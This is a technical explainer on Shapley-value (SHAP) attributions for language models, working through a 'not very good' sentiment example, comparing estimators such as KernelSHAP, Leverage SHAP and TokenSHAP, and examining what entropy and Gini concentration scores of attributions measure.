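# SHAP attributions for language models: what their concentration measures and whether focused attributions indicate interpretable reasoning

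## What does a Shapley attribution of a language model's output say?

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) is a family of methods for explaining a machine-learning model's output. A SHAP explanation gives each piece of the input a number, which is its share of the credit for the output. The rule for dividing the credit is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s as a fair way to split the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) named SHAP and showed that six earlier explanation methods shared a single mathematical form.

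Researchers also apply SHAP to language models, where the pieces of input are words, fragments of words or longer stretches of text. Sometimes SHAP assigns nearly all the credit to a few words. Whether such a focused result shows that the model picked out the words that matter and reasoned clearly from them depends first on what SHAP values measure.

### Tokens, units and payoffs

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* uses the example "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which is eight tokens long because "Krusty" and "Krab" each split in two. The model uses these tokens to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary (about 200,000 in GPT-5) comes next. In the post's example, "No" has the highest probability, roughly 36%. To write a longer answer, the model picks a token, adds it to the text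 and repeats the calculation. At each step, a language model is therefore a classifier with a very large number of classes, so explanation methods for classifiers also apply to it.

To explain an output with Shapley values, an experimenter makes three choices. One is the unit, the piece of input that receives a single score. Tokens are the obvious candidate but can be awkward to read. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, notes that tokenizers often split a blood-pressure reading such as 68/40, and uses whole words as the main unit. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, start with sentences and then break the important ones into phrases or words. They also let the user exclude parts of the prompt, such as fixed template text.

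Another choice is how to remove a unit. The method requires the model's output for every coalition, meaning every subset of units that stays in the input while the rest are removed. Delaunay compares deleting words with replacing them with a mask symbol, while *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) uses a padding symbol as the replacement.

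Finally, the payoff is the number that scores the model's output for a given coalition. In their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) treat removal and payoff together as a "value function" and describe it as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley attribution. Changing this function changes the scores, sometimes a lot, even though the model and the input stay the same.

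### The formula, and "not very good"

Write $N$ for the set of all $n$ units and $v(S)$ for the payoff of a coalition $S$. The Shapley value of unit $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the unit's marginal contribution to $S$: the payoff with the unit minus the payoff without it. The fraction in front is a probability. Shuffle the units into a random order and let them join one at a time; the fraction is the chance that exactly the members of $S$ have joined when $i$ arrives. So the Shapley value is the unit's marginal contribution averaged over all possible orders of joining. (Only the order of joining varies. The words keep their places in the text, so "not" stands in front of "good" whichever of them joins first.)

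In an invented example small enough to work out by hand, a sentiment classifier's input is "not very good". The units are the three words, and the payoff is the log-odds of a positive verdict, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier assigns to "positive". A payoff of zero means the two verdicts are equally likely according to the classifier, and a negative payoff means "negative" is more likely.

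| Words kept | Payoff (log-odds) | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 50% |
| not | −1 | 27% |
| very | 0 | 50% |
| good | 2 | 88% |
| not, very | −1 | 27% |
| not, good | −2 | 12% |
| very, good | 3 | 95% |
| not, very, good | −2 | 12% |

Three words can join in six orders. Each row below gives what each word adds to the payoff at the moment it joins.

| Order of joining | not | very | good |
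|---|---|---|---|
| not, very, good | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| not, good, very | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| very, not, good | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| very, good, not | −5 | 0 | 3 |
| good, not, very | −4 | 0 | 2 |
| good, very, not | −5 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | −17/6 | 1/6 | 4/6 |

The bottom row shows the attribution, about −2.83 for "not", 0.17 for "very" and 0.67 for "good". The scores add up to −2, the payoff of the full phrase.

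The score for "good" is positive, but it averages over two situations. The word adds 2 or 3 when it joins before "not" and subtracts 1 when it joins afterwards. The phrase the classifier read contains "not", so "good" makes the output more negative there.

A simpler method, leave-one-out scoring, skips the averaging and records only the change in payoff when one unit is removed from the full input. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) contrasts it with Shapley values. For this phrase, the leave-one-out scores are −5 for "not", 0 for "very" and −1 for "good". They describe the actual phrase directly and take four model calls instead of eight, a gap that widens very fast as units are added. But they add up to −6, which is three times the payoff to be divided.

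### Four properties

Four properties together single out the Shapley value from every other way of dividing a payoff.

Efficiency means that the scores add up to the payoff of the full input minus the payoff of the empty one. In the example the empty payoff is 0, so the total is −2. The empty payoff is seldom zero for real language models because, as Naudot and colleagues note, an empty string is still a valid input and the model will produce something in response. The scores then divide up the difference the text makes relative to that baseline. Language models also usually choose their tokens partly at random, so the same coalition can give different payoffs on different calls. When the scores are summed, each intermediate coalition's payoff should be both added and subtracted, and so cancel, but payoffs from two separate random draws generally do not cancel. Naudot and colleagues prove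 that the sum is then no longer guaranteed to equal the difference between the full and empty payoffs. They store the first result for each coalition and reuse it, which restores efficiency, though the scores then describe one particular set of draws.

Symmetry means that two units get equal scores if swapping one for the other never changes the payoff. In Delaunay's case of redundant clinical signs, a triage note contains two signs, either of which is enough for the verdict "immediate". Suppose the payoff is 1 if at least one sign is present and 0 otherwise. Whichever sign is added first raises the payoff from 0 to 1, and each comes first in half of the orderings, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/2. Leave-one-out would give both signs zero, because removing either one leaves the payoff at 1. Two copies of the same word need not be symmetric, since their positions in the text may give them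 different effects.

A null player is a unit that never changes the payoff of any coalition it joins, and its score must be zero. Removing "very" from "not very good" has no effect, but "very" is not a null player, because adding it to "good" alone raises the payoff from 2 to 3. This is why its score is 1/6. A word can therefore get credit for an effect it has only in texts other than the original input.

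Additivity means that if one payoff is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of their scores. This is less intuitive than the other properties, but it lets researchers combine explanations of single output tokens into an explanation of a whole answer.

Sarpong and Commey recount why these four properties leave only one rule. Any table of payoffs that assigns zero to the empty set is a sum of all-or-nothing games, in each of which a certain group of units earns a fixed amount if all its members are present and nothing otherwise. In such a game, the null-player property gives units outside the group zero, while symmetry and efficiency force the members to share the amount equally, so the credit for a combination of words is split evenly among them. Additivity then lets us add up each unit's shares across the games.

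For "not very good" the amounts are −1 for "not" alone, 2 for "good" alone, −3 for "not" with "good", 1 for "very" with "good", and −1 for all three together. The score of "not" is therefore −1 − 3/2 − 1/3 = −17/6, the same as before. Nearly two thirds of that score is the word's share of effects that require another word. The largest effect in the table belongs to the pair "not" and "good", but the attribution has no entry for pairs. It splits the −3 equally between the two words, which is the main reason "good" scores so low.

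Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula differently. They treat an explanation as a simplified version of the original model that starts from a base value and adds $\phi_i$ for each unit present. They require that this simplified model match the real output on the full input, that absent units get no credit, and that a unit's score never fall when the model changes so that the unit contributes at least as much to every coalition. Only Shapley values meet all three requirements. The simplified model need not match the real output on coalitions that contain only some of the units. For "very good", it gives 1/6 + 4/6, or about 0.83, while the true payoff is 3.

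Uniqueness also holds only for a given payoff table. The properties determine how to divide the credit after researchers choose the units, the removal method and the payoff, but not how to make those choices. The table has $2^n$ entries, over a million for a sentence of 20 words, so in practice researchers estimate the scores from a sample of coalitions.

### From a single score to a whole answer

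The payoff is easy to define for classification. The model returns a probability for each of a few labels, and the experimenter uses the probability, or log-odds, of the label the model chose. The models Delaunay studies work this way, returning probabilities over a fixed set of options in one pass and writing no text. The payoff is harder to define for an ordinary chatbot because its answer is text, and there is more than one reasonable way to turn text into a number. Monteiro Paes and colleagues call a function that does so a "scalarizer".

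If the model's probabilities are available, one can hold the original answer fixed and measure how probable it remains when parts of the prompt are missing. For an original answer of $\ell$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_\ell$, Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the average log probability

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{\ell} \sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x_S),$$

where $x_S$ is the prompt reduced to coalition $S$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer tokens before position $t$. With $\ell = 1$ this is the familiar log probability of a class. One could also explain each output token separately, but the lists multiply: the Krusty Krab question with a six-token answer gives 8 × 6 = 48 scores. Additivity allows the experimenter to average them into one score per input unit. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) likewise extends SHAP so that an answer of several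 tokens has a single set of input contributions.

Many commercial models return only text, or probabilities for only the top few tokens. The usual alternative is to have the model answer each reduced prompt and score how similar the new answer is to the original. *TokenSHAP* (2024) and Naudot and colleagues represent each answer as a list of numbers and use cosine similarity to measure how closely the two lists point in the same direction.

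These payoffs measure different things. If dropping a sentence from the prompt leads the model to give the same answer in other words, the log probability of the original wording falls, but the similarity score may hardly change. The similarity score also depends on which second model is used to turn the texts into numbers. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that some text-only payoffs produced attributions close to those from log probabilities, but this varied with the model and the task. So an attribution for a generated answer always explains a particular number that stands in for the answer.

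### What "focused" is taken to mean

In the worked example, "not" holds 17/22, or 77%, of the total absolute attribution. Most people would call that focused, but "focused" can refer to four separate claims that are easy to confuse.

The modest claim is that the explanation is short, meaning that a few units hold most of the credit. Anyone can check this from the attribution values, usually with an entropy score, without knowing anything about the model or what a person would think of the input.

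A stronger claim is that the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Nobody can observe that process directly, so for attributions faithfulness has a narrower meaning in practice, which is how well the scores reflect what the output depended on. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives two testable conditions for this. The scores must predict the effects of interventions on the input within some tolerance, and the model's training must have covered interventions of that kind.

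The example shows how demanding the first condition is. If each score is the amount the payoff should lose when the word is removed from the full phrase, removing "not" should raise the payoff by 2.83, but it actually rises by 5. Removing "good" should lower the payoff by 0.67, but it rises by 1, so the predicted sign is wrong. The scores are exact Shapley values, but they average each word's effect over many coalitions, including ones that a single deletion from the full phrase doesn't test. Interventions such as adding words in random order would suit them better. Faithfulness therefore depends on the test, and it comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for grading it, because any explanation simpler than the model loses information and will fail somewhere.

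Plausibility, by contrast, is how convincing an explanation is to people or, for an attribution, how well it agrees with the reasons a person would give. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that researchers commonly measure it by comparing an explanation's highlights with words that human annotators marked as relevant. Asked why "not very good" is negative, most people would presumably point to "not", so the attribution looks plausible, and it would look plausible even if the classifier were responding to something else.

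Jacovi and Goldberg rightly complain that researchers often conflate plausibility with faithfulness, and they cite Lundberg and Lee's original SHAP paper as an example. That paper counts better agreement with human intuition among the method's advantages, but such agreement is evidence of faithfulness only if the model works the way people expect. In Sun's comparison of highlight methods, explanations made of linked pairs of text spans did best on most measures but showed a trade-off between agreement with human annotations and one standard test of faithfulness.

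An explanation can also be useful without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because a sensible-looking highlight would signal a correct answer, but every highlight would be a false account of what the model relied on.

The most ambitious claim is that the model's own reasoning is simple or resembles a person's. Sarpong and Commey separate this from attribution by defining interpretability as a property of a model, namely how far a person who knows its structure can predict, check or change what it does. An attribution only breaks down one prediction into contributions. The Shapley formula supports this distinction because its only inputs are the payoffs. A ten-line program with a list of sentiment words and a rule for negation could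 return the eight payoffs in the table, and so could a neural network with billions of parameters. Both would get the attributions −17/6, 1/6 and 4/6. Inferring from this that they reason in the same way would require what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They list it among the assumptions that evaluation methods tacitly rely on, and the program and the network are a fairly direct counterexample.

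An attribution's brevity could still be evidence that it is faithful, that it matches human reasons, or that the reasoning behind the output was simple or human-like. Brevity guarantees none of these, but it may correlate with them in practice.

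## How are Shapley values estimated with a limited number of model calls?

The accuracy of the scores limits any such correlation, and for language models the scores are nearly always estimates. The Shapley formula requires the payoffs of all $2^n$ coalitions, and each payoff normally takes one model call. The eight-token Krusty Krab question takes 256 calls, and a 100-word paragraph would take about $10^{30}$. Algorithms can compute exact values faster for linear models and decision trees by exploiting their structure. For a model that returns only payoffs, no general method can compute exact values without the full table, because any omitted coalition could have an unexpected payoff.

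Estimators instead evaluate only some of the coalitions, within a sampling budget of $m$ calls. They differ in which coalitions they choose and in how they compute scores from the payoffs.

### Random orders

Permutation sampling follows the definition most closely. It averages each unit's marginal contributions over a random sample of joining orders instead of all of them. Each order passes through $n+1$ coalitions, but the empty and full inputs are the same every time, so each order after the first needs only $n-1$ more calls. For 100 words and 25 orders, the total is 2,477 calls.

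The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over the random orders. Its scores add up to the correct total after even a single order, because the intermediate payoffs cancel. But the individual scores are noisy, because a word's contribution can depend on the order. In "not very good", for example, "not" contributes between −1 and −5. Halving the typical error takes four times as many orders.

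Running every order backwards as well makes the estimates much better. Averaging "not, very, good" with its reverse gives −3 for "not", 0.5 for "very" and 0.5 for "good", compared with exact values of −2.83, 0.17 and 0.67. The other two pairs of orders give −3 and −2.5 for "not", so its range shrinks from four points to half a point. This works because an effect that needs two words, such as the −3 from "not" and "good" together, goes to whichever of them joins later. Reversing the order switches which word that is, so averaging the two orders gives each word half the effect, which is its exact Shapley share.

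Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) prove in *Shapley Values* that one order and its reverse, which together take about $2n$ calls, give exact Shapley values whenever no effect involves more than two units. The remaining error in the example comes from the −1 effect that occurs only when all three words are present. The estimate assigns half of this effect to each word at the ends of the order and none to the middle word, but each word should get a third.

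### KernelSHAP

In permutation sampling, a coalition's payoff helps to score only two units, the one that has just joined and the one that joins next. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the original SHAP paper, uses every payoff for every unit's score. It treats the problem as a regression. The Shapley values are the amounts $\phi_i$ that bring Lundberg and Lee's additive model, a base value plus $\phi_i$ for each unit present, closest to the real payoffs, in the sense of minimising

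$$\sum_{\emptyset \neq S \subsetneq N} w(|S|)\Bigl(v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2, \qquad w(s)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)},$$

subject to the constraint that the amounts add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$. The weight function $w$ is the "kernel" in the name.

With three units, all six coalitions in the sum have a weight of 1/3, so ordinary least squares with the constraint is enough. For "not very good", it again returns −17/6, 1/6 and 4/6. With more units, the weights become very uneven. At $n = 20$, a one-word coalition has nearly 50,000 times the weight of a ten-word coalition. But there are so many ten-word coalitions that their total weight is about a fifth of the total for one-word coalitions.

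The full sum still covers $2^n-2$ coalitions, so KernelSHAP samples them with probabilities proportional to the kernel and fits the regression to the sample. This takes one model call per sampled coalition, plus two for the empty and full inputs.

The size of the sampling error depends mostly on how badly the additive model fits. If the payoff were additive, any $n-1$ coalitions that uniquely determined the amounts would give exact scores. Interactions between units make the estimate noisy, and these are common in language, with negation the obvious example.

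A very small sample may also fail to determine the scores, for instance when two words are either both present or both absent in every sampled coalition. Mayer and Wüthrich point out that KernelSHAP therefore cannot be strictly unbiased, although the bias was negligible in their simulations. They also prove that with large samples, KernelSHAP's error falls at the same square-root rate as permutation sampling's.

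When the budget allows, the version in the widely used SHAP software library evaluates all coalitions of a given size instead of sampling them, which avoids repeated calls. It also pairs each coalition with its complement, the units that the coalition left out. As with reversed orders, pairing gives exact scores if no effect involves more than two units, and here $n-1$ suitable pairs are enough.

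KernelSHAP needs two model calls for a pair of coalitions, while permutation sampling needs about $2n$ for a pair of orders, so a fair comparison has to match the number of calls, not pairs. Mayer and Wüthrich compare the methods both ways on an artificial payoff with ten units. Permutation sampling was clearly more accurate for the same number of pairs, but KernelSHAP was more accurate for the same number of calls.

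Pairing does not always reduce error. *Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) derives the exact condition under which it does for a family of unbiased estimators closely related to KernelSHAP. Pairing always lowers these estimators' error if the payoff never changes sign, but can raise it if the sign changes. Log probabilities are never positive, so pairing always lowers the error when they are the payoff. The log-odds used in the worked example can be positive or negative, so pairing may raise the error.

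### Leverage SHAP

The kernel sets each coalition's weight in the regression, but it is not necessarily the best guide to which coalitions to sample. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, call KernelSHAP's sampling choice heuristic and replace it with sampling by leverage score. A data point's leverage score measures how much the fit depends on that point, and sampling by leverage is a standard way to solve a huge regression from few observations.

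Computing leverage scores for $2^n$ coalitions would normally be infeasible, but Musco and Witter prove that here the score of a coalition of size $s$ is simply one divided by the number of coalitions of that size. Sampling by leverage therefore means picking a size between 1 and $n-1$ with equal probability, then picking a random coalition of that size. KernelSHAP draws very small and very large coalitions too often. Leverage SHAP corrects for the sampling probabilities when it fits the regression, and it still pairs coalitions and avoids repeats. In tests that switched these features off one at a time, pairing alone cut the error by a factor of about four or more.

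The method guarantees that on the order of $n \log n$ model calls are enough for the sampled regression to fit nearly as well as the full one. The accuracy of the scores depends on how well an additive model can fit the payoffs, so the guarantee is weakest for inputs with strong interactions. Other researchers proved comparable guarantees for KernelSHAP in 2025.

Musco and Witter tested the methods on eight tabular datasets, using tree-based models for which they could compute the exact scores. They measured relative squared error, the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared exact scores. On a crime dataset with 101 inputs and a budget of $10n$ calls (about 1,000), it averaged 0.118 for plain KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the library's version and 0.014 for Leverage SHAP. The square roots of these averages correspond to errors of about 34%, 15% and 12% of the size of the scores.

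### Correcting a cheap approximation

More recent estimators make use of additivity. Choose any function $f$ that roughly imitates the payoff $v$. Then

$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(f) + \phi_i(v-f).$$

If $f$ has a convenient form, such as a linear model or a set of decision trees, we can compute the first term exactly without calling the language model. Only the second term needs sampling. It is small when the imitation is good, so its sampling noise is small too.

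Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, turn this into a procedure. They sample coalitions, divide the sample into ten parts, fit $f$ to nine of them and estimate the correction from the tenth. They repeat this with each part held out in turn and average the ten results. They use held-out coalitions for the correction because $f$ fits the coalitions it was trained on unusually well, so a correction based on those would be too small.

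With $40n$ calls, the tree-based version had an average relative squared error of 0.00014 across eight tabular datasets. Leverage SHAP's error was 3.4 times as high, KernelSHAP's 6.5 times and permutation sampling's 11 times. With few calls, the tree-based version did worse than KernelSHAP, since the trees have to learn the payoff first. The comparison may also be somewhat biased in its favor, because for datasets with 30 or more inputs, the model that Witter and colleagues explained was itself a random forest, which decision trees should approximate easily.

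### How the error falls with the budget

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* that the sampling methods all approximate the payoff by a simpler function, implicitly or explicitly. For a large enough budget, a method's mean squared error is roughly the variance of the approximation error, weighted by how the method samples, divided by the number of calls. Budgets that grow only slightly faster than $n$ are enough for this formula to hold. The crudest estimators approximate the payoff by zero, KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP use the best additive fit, and Witter and colleagues' method uses its learned function $f$.

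Liu and colleagues also used the formula to design their own estimator, EASE. It uses a fifth of the budget on a pilot sample to find the coalition sizes at which its approximation is worst, then samples more heavily at those sizes. On six real tasks with budgets of up to $200n$ calls, EASE had lower error than existing methods over most of that range. The gains were large when the units were image patches or batches of training data, but small on three tabular tasks, where an additive approximation already seemed to capture most of the payoff. In artificial games, its advantage over Witter and colleagues' method also shrank as single-unit and pairwise effects came to dominate.

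Li and colleagues prove that the number of calls needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of units, $n$, without the extra logarithmic factor in earlier results. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of calls. The bound is for the worst case, so it is only a loose guide to how many calls to make in practice. For 100 units and payoffs between −1 and 1, it requires about 1.2 million calls to be 95% sure that the whole list of scores is within a distance of 0.1 of the true one, where distance is the square root of the summed squared errors. That is a tiny fraction of the roughly $10^{30}$ calls needed for an exact calculation, but far more than anyone would make to explain one answer.

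None of these comparisons from 2024 to 2026 used text, which may well be harder for methods that rely on an additive fit. The most direct measurements for language come from Yang and colleagues, who explained classifiers built on BERT, a language model from 2018. One classified Yelp restaurant reviews as positive or negative. Another used the MNLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Exact values were infeasible to compute, so they used permutation sampling with 25 orders as the reference. They then measured the rank correlation between each method's ordering of the tokens and the reference ordering, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

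| Method | Time per review | Rank correlation with reference, Yelp | Rank correlation with reference, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 calls | 1.9 s | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 calls | 3.5 s | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 calls | 33 s | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 calls | 123 s | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Second run of the reference method | 184 s | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The last row is a practical ceiling, since the reference itself varies from one run to the next. Yang and colleagues found that budgets of 25, 200 and 2,000 calls are typical in published work. At 25 and 200 calls, the ranking is mostly noise and changes with the random seed.

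### Shortcuts for text

One way to reduce the number of model calls is to use fewer units. Monteiro Paes and colleagues' sentence-first approach does this, and so does PartitionSHAP, a method in the SHAP library that arranges the tokens in a tree of nested spans. PartitionSHAP splits the text in two and credits each part with its contribution, averaged over the cases where the other part is present and absent. It then splits the parts in the same way until it reaches the limit on model calls. Tokens in any span that remains unsplit share that span's credit equally.

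If it splits the example into "not" and "very good" and then stops, the four payoffs it has used give −3 to "not" and 1 to "very good", so "very" and "good" each get 0.5. They get equal values because the method has only measured them together, not because they matter equally. Their exact values are 0.17 and 0.67.

Another way is to make each call faster. In *TextGenSHAP* (2023), Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues combine a hierarchy of text spans with faster text generation, including speculative decoding, in which the model checks several guessed tokens at once instead of generating them one by one. They report cutting the time for token-level explanations of long inputs from hours to minutes. The scores are still computed from the model's responses to altered inputs, unlike those from the fastest method.

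Amortisation requires no calls to the explained model at explanation time. Yang and colleagues computed scores for thousands of texts, using 25 random orders for each, and trained a second BERT model to predict the scores from the text. This model scores a new text in a single pass of under 50 milliseconds. Its rank correlation with the reference was higher than that of KernelSHAP with 2,000 calls on the Yelp reviews (0.61), but lower on MNLI (0.42).

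The predictor did well with about 5,000 training reviews, which take roughly 250 hours to prepare on one graphics processor at 184 seconds each. Including this preparation, the predictor takes less total computing time than KernelSHAP with 2,000 calls per review only after about 27,500 reviews, and a different classifier would need its own predictor. Training partly carries over to other kinds of review. A predictor trained on Yelp reviews reached a correlation of about 0.50 on film reviews, compared with 0.46 for KernelSHAP with 100 calls.

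A more basic concern is that the predictor scores a text without any data on how the classifier responds when words are removed from that text. It relies on patterns from other texts, for example that emotional words usually decide the sentiment. If the classifier treated one review unusually, the predicted scores would probably not reflect it. Yang and colleagues partly address this by starting from the predicted scores and adding a few random orders of the actual text. With two orders, the correlation on Yelp was 0.64, compared with 0.52 for two orders without the predicted scores. With five orders, the gap shrank to 0.71 versus 0.69.

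### What TokenSHAP computes

*TokenSHAP* describes its method as a Monte Carlo estimate of Shapley values for prompts to large language models. The procedure starts with the $n$ coalitions that leave out exactly one token and adds a random sample of others. Each token's score is the average payoff of the coalitions that contain it minus the average payoff of those that do not. This difference lacks the coalition-size weights that define the Shapley value, although it resembles a marginal contribution.

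Consider first what happens with the leave-one-out coalitions alone. Write $v_{-i}$ for the payoff when only unit $i$ is missing and $\bar v$ for the average of these $n$ payoffs. Just one of the coalitions lacks unit $i$, and the other $n-1$ contain it, so the score is

$$\hat\phi_i=\frac{n\bar v-v_{-i}}{n-1}-v_{-i}=\frac{n}{n-1}\,(\bar v-v_{-i})=\frac{n}{n-1}\,(\ell_i-\bar\ell),$$

where $\ell_i = v(N)-v_{-i}$ is the leave-one-out score and $\bar\ell$ is the average of those scores. The result is the leave-one-out score minus the average, stretched slightly. It ranks the units exactly as leave-one-out does, and the scores always add up to zero, whatever the model's output.

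For "not very good", the leave-one-out scores of −5, 0 and −1 average −2, so the rule returns −4.5, 3 and 1.5. The word "very" gets a score of 3 even though removing it from the phrase changes nothing. TokenSHAP normalises its scores at the end, but rescaling cannot supply information about word combinations that the procedure never tested.

As printed, the algorithm always reduces to this case. It sets the total number of coalitions to the smaller of $n$ and a chosen share of all possible coalitions, then draws the total minus $n$ additional coalitions at random. Since the total is never above $n$, it draws none. "Smaller" is presumably a slip for "larger", because the paper's text and one of its experiments both involve additional coalitions.

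With extras, the rule moves towards something else. Over all $2^n$ coalitions, half contain unit $i$ and half do not, and each coalition without $i$ has exactly one partner that differs only by including it. The difference between the two averages is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\ni i}v(S)-\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\not\ni i}v(S)=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

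The right-hand side is the Banzhaf value, which John Banzhaf proposed in the 1960s as a measure of voting power. It averages a unit's marginal contributions, weighting all coalitions equally, and does not satisfy efficiency.

Wang and Jia (2022) use the same identity deliberately in *Data Banzhaf*, where the units are training examples and the payoff is the trained model's accuracy. They call the difference of averages the "maximum sample reuse" estimator because every payoff contributes to every unit's score. They prefer the Banzhaf value because its rankings change less when payoffs are noisy. They also prove that no way of sampling coalitions makes this difference of averages equal the Shapley value in general, so more model calls cannot turn TokenSHAP's rule into a Shapley estimator.

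The table applies the different methods to the example. The last column gives the share of the total absolute attribution that "not" holds.

| Method | not | very | good | Sum | Share of "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | −2.83 | 0.17 | 0.67 | −2 | 77% |
| Leave-one-out | −5 | 0 | −1 | −6 | 83% |
| PartitionSHAP after one split | −3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 | 75% |
| TokenSHAP's rule, leave-one-out coalitions only | −4.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 50% |
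| TokenSHAP's rule, all coalitions (Banzhaf value) | −2.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −1.75 | 73% |

With three words, the Banzhaf and Shapley values are close. They can differ more as the text gets longer, because the Shapley value gives each coalition size the same total weight, while the Banzhaf value gives each coalition the same weight, and most coalitions contain about half of the units. With 20 units, 88% of coalitions keep between 7 and 13 of them. Banzhaf scores for a 20-word prompt therefore mainly describe how the model responds to texts with about half of their words missing.

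Sampling coalitions can also take too many model calls to be practical. In *TokenSHAP*'s accuracy experiment, adding random coalitions to the leave-one-out coalitions improved accuracy only once the sample covered about 40% of all coalitions, which would be about 420,000 calls for a 20-token prompt. A user who can't run that many calls would do about as well with leave-one-out scores, which take 21.

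The main evidence for TokenSHAP is a test with injected words. The experimenters inserted random words at random places in prompts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for language models, and checked whether the original words received higher scores than the inserted ones. The difference in mean score was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when Llama 3 rated the words, and 0.017 when scores were assigned at random. Random scores don't depend on which words were inserted, so the 0.017 must come from chance or the set-up, and about half of TokenSHAP's 0.033 could too. Plain leave-one-out scores would probably also pass this test, since deleting a stray word usually changes the answer little.

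## What do entropy and other concentration scores measure?

The simplest concentration score is the largest unit's share of the total. For "not very good", it ranged from 50% to 83% across the estimators in the last table. This score doesn't depend on how the remaining credit is divided among the other words. More elaborate scores use all the attributions, but they can give conflicting results, and some change with the length of the text.

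### From attributions to scores

All of these scores start by turning attributions into shares. If $\phi_i$ is the attribution of unit $i$, its share is

$$p_i = \frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} |\phi_j|}.$$

Taking the absolute value makes a word count the same whether it raises or lowers the payoff. In "not very good", the absolute attributions of 17/6, 1/6 and 4/6 add to 22/6, so the shares are 17/22 for "not", 1/22 for "very" and 4/22 for "good".

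The top-$k$ share is the sum of the $k$ largest shares. Here it is 77% for $k=1$ and 95% for $k=2$.

Entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log p_i,$$

where a unit with a share of zero adds nothing. Suppose someone draws one unit at random, using the shares as probabilities. Entropy measures how unpredictable the draw is. It is 0 if one unit holds everything and $\log n$ if all $n$ units have equal shares. For the example it is 0.94 bits with base-2 logarithms, or 0.65 nats with natural logarithms. Papers use both, so their figures are not always directly comparable.

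The effective number of units, $e^H$ with $H$ in nats or $2^H$ with $H$ in bits, is easier to interpret. For the example it is 1.9, so the credit is as spread out as if 1.9 words held equal shares. Normalised entropy, $H/\log n$, divides the entropy by its maximum to give a score from 0 to 1, which is 0.59 for the example. *BEExAI* (2024), a benchmark for explanation methods, also rescales its entropy score to this range.

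The Gini coefficient runs the other way, so a higher value means more concentration. With the shares sorted from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(n)}$, it is

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{n} p_{(k)}\,\frac{n-k+\frac12}{n}.$$

The score is 0 when all units have equal shares and $1-1/n$ when one of the $n$ units has the entire total, so the maximum for three words is 0.67. "Not very good" scores 0.48.

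### Where the scores come from

The Gini coefficient began in economics as a measure of wealth inequality. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, recommended it to engineers as a measure of how much a few coefficients dominate a signal. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, applied it to the absolute values of attributions, including those from DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks. They wanted sparse attributions because a customer or regulator asking about a loan decision needs a short answer.

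Later papers that use entropy usually cite Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020). *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* defines the "complexity" of an explanation as the entropy of its features' shares of the total absolute attribution, on the grounds that people can process only a limited amount of information. The paper assesses complexity alongside faithfulness and sensitivity to small changes in the input, and says that an explanation that gives every feature equal weight may still be faithful. Low entropy was therefore meant to indicate that an explanation is easy to take in, separately from whether it is accurate.

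The formula only approximates how easy an explanation is to understand. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a survey of such measures, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) define complexity as the mental effort an explanation demands, but note that the computational definitions all measure its size in some form.

### What happens to negative scores

Setting negative attributions to zero is another way to obtain non-negative shares. Subhash and colleagues describe faithfulness measures that also consider only features with positive scores. In "not very good", zeroing leaves "not" with no share, "very" with 1/5 and "good" with 4/5. Entropy falls to 0.72 bits, so the attribution looks more focused, but the top word is now "good", even though the classifier labels the phrase negative.

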